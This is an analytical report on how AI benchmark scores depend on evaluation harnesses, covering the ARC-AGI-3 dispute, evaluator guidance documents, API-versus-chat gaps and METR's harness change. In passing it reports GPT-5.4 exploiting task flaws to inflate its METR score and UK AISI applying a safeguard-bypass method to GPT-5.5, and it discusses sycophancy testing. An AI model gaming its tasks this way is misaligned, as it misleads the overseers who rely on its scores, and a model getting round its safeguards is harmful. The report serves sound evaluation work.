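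The budget is a bigger source of uncertainty. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, and after Opus 4.8 exceeded that limit, the foundation announced a strict cap on spending per game. Yet every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000. If a cap cut some of Sol's games short in July, part of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came from letting Astra play longer.

### ARC Prize's case for a plain interface

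ARC Prize argues from the benchmark's purpose, which is to measure what a model can learn without help from people who know the task. The Duke test is good evidence that a task-specific harness can hide a model's inability to learn a new game. But retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of any game, so the Duke result doesn't justify leaving them out. Chollet also distinguishes between features that contain knowledge of the task and features that don't.

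The foundation then argues that a shared interface makes scores comparable because every model gets the same information and the same chance to take notes, so differences in score come from the models. This is true, but the differences may come from how well each model takes notes under unfamiliar conditions, which is a narrower skill than learning a game.

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, because the harness supplies everything needed and the model only has to decide what to write down. This demand is reasonable, since a person who knew they would forget their thoughts after every move would write careful notes. Astra did something similar by developing a compact shorthand for objects, coordinates, rules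 and unfinished plans.

The demand makes a pass more informative than a failure. A model that solves the games with the Standard harness has shown that it can learn them, but a failing score doesn't distinguish a model that can't learn them from one that only failed to write down what it learned.

The Standard harness is also in some tension with ARC Prize's own testing policy, which aims to give people and AI systems the same procedure so that nobody benefits from extra information or context. The foundation therefore treats results from PRO-LONG separately, because that harness let Astra write and run code, while human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But human testers could remember what they had just been thinking. In this respect, the adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is, although a model's retained reasoning may be more exact than a person's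 memory.

### OpenAI's case for the settings it deploys

OpenAI says it trains its models to think in private messages that stay in the conversation, and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long. ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, run the models the same way. The official harness removed both forms of memory, so OpenAI concludes that the low score reflected the harness's settings. It recommends comparing models with evaluations that use the settings it deploys.

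Outsiders can't check how OpenAI trains its models, but the claim is plausible, and the company's public API documentation describes both features. The claim that the settings caused much of the low score has better support. ARC Prize also found a large effect when it tested Astra on games that OpenAI had not been able to practise on in public. Because that test used a different model, it can't give the exact size of the effect for Sol, but it shows that the effect doesn't appear only in OpenAI's own tests.

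The recommendation is harder to accept in full. An evaluation with OpenAI's settings is the right way to predict what a ChatGPT or Codex user will get. But it doesn't settle how to evaluate a model from another company, whose API may manage memory differently or leave that to the customer.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the answer. It published its post five days after Claude Opus 5 set a new record, and the settings it recommends nearly tripled its own score. Those settings also come with the API it wants developers to use instead of an older one. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it's a reason to give more weight to ARC Prize's results than to OpenAI's.

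### Memory and the neutrality of a minimal interface

OpenAI documents both retained reasoning and compaction, so the dispute is about whether memory is part of what ARC-AGI-3 should measure. ARC Prize lists four abilities: exploring, modelling the environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a strategy. It doesn't list managing notes. Even if modelling arguably includes deciding what to remember, a model also needs its earlier conclusions for the other three abilities. The missing memory is therefore a serious confounder for the claim that a low Standard score proves a model lacks these abilities, but not for claims about whether a model can manage without its provider's memory features.

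A minimal interface is neutral only between models that put their reasoning in the same place. Two models could be equally good at learning games, but one explains its reasoning in every visible reply, while the other reasons privately and replies only "ACTION1". The Standard harness returns the first model's reasoning with the next request and deletes the second model's. The first model will score higher, even though the harness ran the same code for both.

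ARC Prize's thread of 1 June shows that real models differed in this way. The new prompt reduced the disadvantage by inviting models to write notes, but a model trained to reason in private still has to copy its conclusions into the reply, and it may be unclear which ones it will need later. Sol's low score came after this change, so the new prompt evidently did not solve the problem.

The choice of API could favour one company too. The Decoder reports that it is unresolved whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's API already offered. If it did, the harness was only nominally provider-neutral. Rolling truncation could also cause problems for Anthropic's newer models, because their API may reject or drop reasoning after a harness edits the conversation.

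Adapters still leave a fairness problem. A provider that writes a better summariser can raise its score without improving the model, and a small developer may have no such software to offer. Customers benefit from a good summariser, so an adapter score is more informative about the system they buy than about which model learns better.

### Scores from different conditions side by side

By September, six figures were in circulation, from two sets of games and two kinds of harness.

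| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with both settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

In July, The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. It noted that OpenAI had not used the official test environment, but Sol's score also came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. The public games seem to be easier for models of that period, since Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private games with the official harness. If the two settings had the same proportional effect on the semi-private games, Sol would have scored about 22% there, well below Opus 5. This estimate is rough,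 and Opus 5 might also have scored higher with other settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the foundation had time to test the model at only one effort level.

ARC Prize has contributed to the confusion about the two sets. It said in its June thread that it designed the public games to be easier than the semi-private ones, but in its testing policy it describes the public games as harder.

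The September comparison was more misleading. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the scores that spread were Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, and admits that it had published them without mentioning the harness. Of the 92-point difference, about 55 points separate the two models on the Standard harness, and the other 37 separate Astra's best results on the two harnesses. The gap between the models is still very large, but readers who saw only the 92-point difference could not know that part of it came from a change of harness.

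The choice of effort level also affected the headline score. TNW found that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published post gave 99.99%, close to the result at high effort. Taking the best of six runs makes little difference when all of them are near 100%, but it would matter much more with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

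### Labels and the results since September

ARC Prize promised in September to publish both results from then on, clearly labeled. This is a sensible remedy because the two scores measure different things. The Standard score also remains useful because, with the adapter, the strongest models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to rank them.

Labelling scores by harness works only if each label stays with its score. ARC Prize's *Results*, which summarises scores up to 20 November 2026, has columns for the date, provider, model and benchmark, but not the harness. It gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model.

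| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The GPT-6 figure must come from the adapter, since Astra's best Standard score was 62.7%, while the GPT-5.6 figure comes from the plain harness. ARC Prize's own summary therefore pairs the two numbers that TNW had to distinguish.

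The high scores for Google's and Anthropic's models may also be adapter results, but the summary doesn't make this clear. If Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% with the Standard harness, it beat Astra by 35 points under the same conditions, but if it needed an adapter, it finished about two points behind. TNW also mentions a harness from Nvidia with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, but Nvidia isn't that model's provider, so the result fits neither of ARC Prize's two categories.

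ARC Prize could make the pairs of scores more useful in two ways. It could test a few older models with adapters, starting with Sol, so that readers can compare generations under both conditions. It could also run some games with only retained reasoning and others with only compaction, to find out which one matters. At Astra's average cost per game at maximum effort, ten games under each of these conditions would cost roughly $6,000 to $10,000, less than any of the twelve Astra runs in the table.

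## What third-party evaluators are asked to do

Every outside evaluator of an AI agent has to decide, as ARC Prize did, how much of the provider's software to use with the model. Four documents offer voluntary guidance on that choice and on smaller ones, such as prompt templates and default settings.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. *Best Practice*, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and still cites it as a draft. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the network. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations. The fourth document, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), comes from OpenAI, whose models these organisations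 test.

| Document | What evaluators should do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST draft | Document the test's settings and consider sensitivity to prompts | How to measure that sensitivity |
| International Network | Record templates, settings, provider, code version and full logs | Tests of agents |
| AEF-1 | Obtain sufficient access, and disclose settings and agent software | Which access each test needs |
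| OpenAI | Match the harness to the claim, and report it with the budget | Prompt formats and changes to the API |

### Settings and prompt formats

The International Network has a strict rule for scoring: "Evaluation of outputs should always be comparable", with the same criteria and graders for every model. It is more flexible about prompts and settings, because testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly shows little about what it can do.

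The distinction is useful, but a shared scorer doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. RedSage-Bench applied its strict rule to every model, and the rule rejected nearly all of Primus-Merged's correct answers. The network partly addresses this problem by telling evaluators to read transcripts and to check automated judges against human judgments.

Evaluators should also justify their sampling settings, report reasoning effort, state whether safeguards were on, and "document the provider used and any known serving details". They should save the complete logs, including the judge's, along with the prompt templates and the exact version of the code. These records would let someone else work out why a score changed.

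The network's check for degraded models uses too few questions. A provider may serve a model with compressed weights or a faulty chat template, for example. To catch this, the network asks evaluators to compare results on an "exploratory set" with published scores, but it suggests only two to five items for that set. A model with 80% accuracy gets at least three of five questions right 94% of the time, and one that has degraded to 60% still does so 68% of the time. Detecting that fall takes about 40 questions, and detecting a fall of five points takes nearly 600 (with a 90% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm). Even with enough questions, the published score may come from a different harness, which would make the comparison less reliable.

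The network also recommends tuning prompts on 70–80% of the items and reporting the score on the rest. This keeps evaluators from reporting a prompt that scored well only by chance. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, however, it leaves only 40 to 59 for the final score. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is six to seven points, about twice that of the full set. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a small benchmark probably needs a smaller share for tuning.

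The network treats prompt format mainly as something to adjust until it suits the model. NIST's draft also treats it as a source of error. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that an analysis may not account for prompt format or conditions in the task environment, although "variations in these factors may introduce random or systematic variations". The Princeton researchers want evaluators to measure this variation by rewording requests, reordering data fields, simulating API errors and running each task several times.

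The researchers' own tests covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Agents often handled timeouts and malformed responses well but failed when the same request was worded differently. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. Still, an evaluator who tests only for technical faults could miss the more common weakness, sensitivity to wording.

### Access and time

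AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) quote this requirement in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and object that the standard doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. That can depend partly on how the evaluation is scored. Likelihood scoring, for example, needs token probabilities, which the paper classes as "grey-box" access, a level above sending prompts and reading replies.

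SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluator that helped develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. SecureBio tests pre-release models in a form as close as possible to what customers will get, and also requests versions without safety filters or safety training. With both, an evaluator can tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a working safeguard. In its reports, SecureBio names the frameworks, agent software, tools and settings used for each result, and states when its access was insufficient.

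Evaluators may also have too little time to check their harness. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With so little time, evaluators will probably run the harness they already have, including any outdated assumptions in its code.

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities can't always publish everything. The UK AI Security Institute summarises a paper in which its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency except for sensitive material, such as datasets on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Most of what a reader needs to judge the harness isn't sensitive. Evaluators can publish the reasoning effort, token limits and extraction code without revealing any test questions.

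### OpenAI's three claims

OpenAI recommends that evaluators choose a harness according to the claim they want to support.

| Claim | Suitable harness |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible set-up that a capable user would choose |
| One model outperforms another | One shared harness, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance |
| Safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question |

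Under this scheme, both ARC-AGI-3 scores are legitimate, since the adapter score supports a claim about capability and the Standard score supports a comparison.

The scheme also treats the budget as part of the result. When UK AISI raised the limit in a cyberattack test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI therefore recommends describing a score that is still rising at the budget limit as a lower bound. Where an attacker can keep trying, it also suggests reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $20 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $400 on average. Many attackers could afford that, so the 5% score alone could understate the risk.

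OpenAI asks evaluators to report the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards and budget, and to say when they change the harness between evaluations. It doesn't ask them to vary prompt formats. It also leaves open how to test what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives people. A harness that lets a model work for longer may change these tendencies as well as the model's ability.

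### The Codex baseline

OpenAI also asks capability evaluators to treat Codex, its coding agent, as "a common floor for OpenAI models". Evaluators may use other harnesses too, but OpenAI wants them to run at least a baseline through the interface that users are likely to rely on.

The case for this is strongest in tests for dangerous abilities. If an evaluator's own harness loses the model's notes or handles its tool calls badly, the test can miss an ability that anyone with a Codex subscription could use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, the summarising feature that also helped on ARC-AGI-3. Outside testers at UK AISI also used Codex to build a harness that applied one method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards across many harmful requests.

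The request also makes an independent test depend on software from the company under test. OpenAI can change Codex's instructions, tools or rules for summarising at any time, and any of these can affect a score. Codex's command-line version is open source, so an evaluator can read the code and keep a copy of one version. But the copy doesn't protect against changes on OpenAI's servers, and it may stop working with new models.

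OpenAI also suggests using the command-line version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. This is harder to defend, because OpenAI runs its own models in Codex, and other developers may have trained theirs to work with different tools. A rival model could lose points because it wasn't trained to use Codex, much as models that reason in private lost points on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also proposes using several harnesses chosen in advance, which is better if someone other than OpenAI chooses them.

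AEF-1 gives evaluators a reason to keep control over their methods, as SecureBio does in applying it. An evaluator with that control can accept the Codex baseline without relying on it, by running a fixed version of Codex alongside an independent harness and publishing both scores. If Codex scores much higher, the independent harness is probably understating what the model can do. If Codex scores lower, it is a weak lower bound for that test.

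### API scores and chat products

Products don't always bring out more of a model's ability than a plain API does. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven chat systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) and to the closest matching models in the providers' APIs. They used nine benchmarks, six on knowledge and reasoning and three on social bias, sycophancy and factual reliability.

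The researchers tried to make the two routes as similar as they could. They switched off memory and chat history, opened a new browser session for each trial, and submitted each prompt to both routes within seconds. They turned off tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search couldn't be turned off, so they told the model not to use it. A program stripped the formatting from the chat replies, and then the same scorer graded the replies from both routes. Each system answered every question five times through each route.

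Scores were an average of 3.4 points higher through the API than through the chat product, and the difference ranged from 1.9 to 4.6 points for individual systems. Results were also more consistent through the API. Two attempts at the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time through the chat product.

The gap varied so much between tests that it changed the order of some models from the same company.

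| Test | System | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

The largest gap was in the sycophancy test. It uses posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, each paired with a version that reverses who was at fault. A model fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the chat product, so an evaluator who tested only the API would have underestimated how sycophantic the product is.

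Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat results through the API. Adding system prompts that people had published for these products made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chat product's, but the average absolute gap in accuracy across the five systems tested barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting had no significant effect in any of eight trials, and changing the reasoning budget had a significant effect in only one of eight.

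Scores may differ between the API and the chat window because the two use different models. Providers don't disclose which version answers in a chat window, so Wang and colleagues could match the models only by name and documentation. On WinoGrande, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in accuracy and 18.4 points lower in consistency in ChatGPT than through the API. Sometimes routing questions to a weaker model would produce that pattern, but so would other hidden steps.

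The average gap may also be smaller on complete benchmarks. For the six general tests, the researchers used 858 questions that an earlier project had selected as especially informative. Parupudi found that the questions that best distinguish between models tend to be the most fragile, so a selected set could exaggerate the effect of changing the interface.

These doubts are about the size and cause of the gap, and evaluators still can't assume that an API score describes the product. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about ChatGPT should put at least a sample of the questions to ChatGPT itself, although Wang and colleagues warn that a provider's terms may forbid automated use of its website.

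### How METR changed its harness

An evaluator who replaces a harness has to find out how much of any change in scores comes from the replacement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, did this in January 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time that a skilled person needs for it. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

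P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, a small loss of performance can shorten the horizon a lot. Suppose β is 0.6 and a model has a horizon of four hours. If a new harness reduces the same model's success on four-hour tasks from 50% to 43%, with the same change in log-odds at every other length, the horizon falls to about 2.9 hours.

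METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports two main changes. METR moved from Vivaria, software it built in 2023, to UK AISI's Inspect. It also revised the tasks, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with the new tasks and software. The estimates changed somewhat, but most stayed within the old uncertainty intervals.

Checking whether the new estimates fall within those intervals is a weak test of whether the new software had an effect. The old and new suites share many tasks, so much of the error from METR's choice of tasks is common to both estimates. Two estimates of the same model should therefore be closer than the intervals suggest. The new figures also combine the effects of new tasks and new software. Running the unchanged tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect isolates the effect of the software, and an evaluator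 can do this with a few models before moving the rest to Inspect.

METR's reporting is a better example for others. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels its results as version 1.0 or 1.1, keeps the old series available, and links to the raw data and analysis code. Readers can therefore avoid comparing an old estimate for one model with a new estimate for another. OpenAI also praises METR for using a small set of reusable harnesses within each batch of results.

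Evaluators sometimes need to modify a standard harness for a particular model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR used the same agent software for most of its earlier tests but modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Such changes need a note beside the score because a version number doesn't show them.

Evaluators also need to state which rule they used to count successes. OpenAI reports that METR's test of GPT-5.4 first gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. After human reviewers found that the model had exploited flaws in some of the tasks, METR stopped counting those successes, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

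### When the evaluator owns the interface

An evaluator can also define the interface and have model providers adapt to it. NIST does this in its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which tests models on data it keeps secret. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the programme is open to "Any model that can adhere to the API" and meets the evaluation criteria.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons), 10,000 on human genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising emergencies in images. Each has a numbered dataset, a test plan and a fixed metric. The models receive text and images and reply in text. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period.

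This protects the test from changes in any provider's API. If a company moves its answers to a different block, it has to update the code that connects its model to NIST, but the test doesn't change. NIST can also revise its own interface on a schedule and tell every participant in advance. The *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan*, from another NIST programme, covers the connection in more detail. It includes an "invocation contract" for running participants' submitted systems and specifies their output formats.

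An evaluator that owns the interface can still misread a model's answers. AITE scores the quantum-dot test by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the model's numbers and the correct ones. Suppose a model is off by 1 on each of 640 trials, and the scorer misreads one further reply so that it appears to be off by 100. That one reply raises the mean squared error from 1 to 16.6. An interface that accepts only a number in a named field would avoid most such errors.

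The connecting code can also affect the score. One company might submit a bare model, while another adds software that checks each answer and tries again. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) says that published results will give the dataset, task, model name, metric, score and uncertainty. That list omits the model's settings and the software around the model, so readers could mistake a difference in software for a difference between models.

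It is too early to judge how well the arrangement works. AITE began with results from a single model, and a small evaluator has less power than a government agency to make companies adapt. Most evaluators will have to keep using interfaces that providers control.

### A specification for evaluation interfaces

Neither OpenAI nor the International Network requires providers to announce API changes in advance or to keep old models available for comparison. Evaluators could ask for such commitments when they negotiate access. The table lists six terms that a provider could accept, based on the failures of 2026.

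| Term | What the provider undertakes | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned contract | Each version covers the allowed settings for each model as well as the message format | Opus 4.7 rejected temperatures that the API version still allowed |
| Explicit defaults | Each reply lists every setting in force, including those the request left out | Default effort fell from high to medium in Opus 5.5 |
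| Typed outputs | Answers, reasoning, tool calls, refusals and errors have separate labels | Harnesses scored refusals and error messages as answers |
| No silent changes | The API reports dropped content or a substitute model without a special request | Opus 5.5 lost earlier reasoning while the request succeeded |
| Notice of change | A dated list shows which old requests will fail or behave differently | Evaluators discovered changes through errors or odd scores |
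| Overlap period | Old and new models run side by side under the new version | Evaluators could not separate a new model from a new interface |

Typed outputs can't label refusals that the model writes in ordinary prose, so the scorer still has to recognise those. Evaluators also have duties under such a contract, including sending every setting that matters to the test and saving what the API reports about each reply.

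The overlap period allows an evaluator to divide a change in score into two parts. Suppose an old model scored 70% under the old interface and its successor scores 75% under the new one. The evaluator runs the old model under the new interface and gets 64%:

effect of the interface = 64 − 70 = −6 points

effect of the model = 75 − 64 = +11 points

Without the extra run, the evaluator would report an improvement of five points, less than half of the difference between the models under the same conditions. The split between the model's effect and the interface's effect can depend on which interface is used to compare the models, because an interface change that lowers the old model's score may not lower the new one's. If the new model also accepts the old interface, the evaluator can check this with a fourth run.

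The extra run doesn't have to be large, because the evaluator can put the same questions to the old model under both interfaces. If 10% of its answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference on 500 questions is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.9 for two separate samples of 500 questions at 70% accuracy. Charnock and colleagues likewise argue that outsiders need continued access to superseded models to repeat earlier evaluations.

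Keeping old models running is the most expensive of the six terms, because they occupy hardware that the provider could use for newer ones. A provider could limit the cost by offering them only to registered evaluators, with low usage limits and for a fixed number of months. Listing the settings in each reply should take very little extra work, because the provider's system must already have them. A provider may sometimes have to make a sudden change for security reasons, such as when attackers exploit a feature, but it can still record the change and give evaluators temporary, supervised access to the old behaviour.

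Giving evaluators a separate, stable interface would create a risk, because the more it differs from the product, the less its scores apply to what customers use, as the comparison of APIs with chat products suggests. The provider should therefore declare the differences. Evaluators can check that declaration by sending some of their questions through the ordinary product, and can run statistical tests on saved replies to look for unannounced changes.
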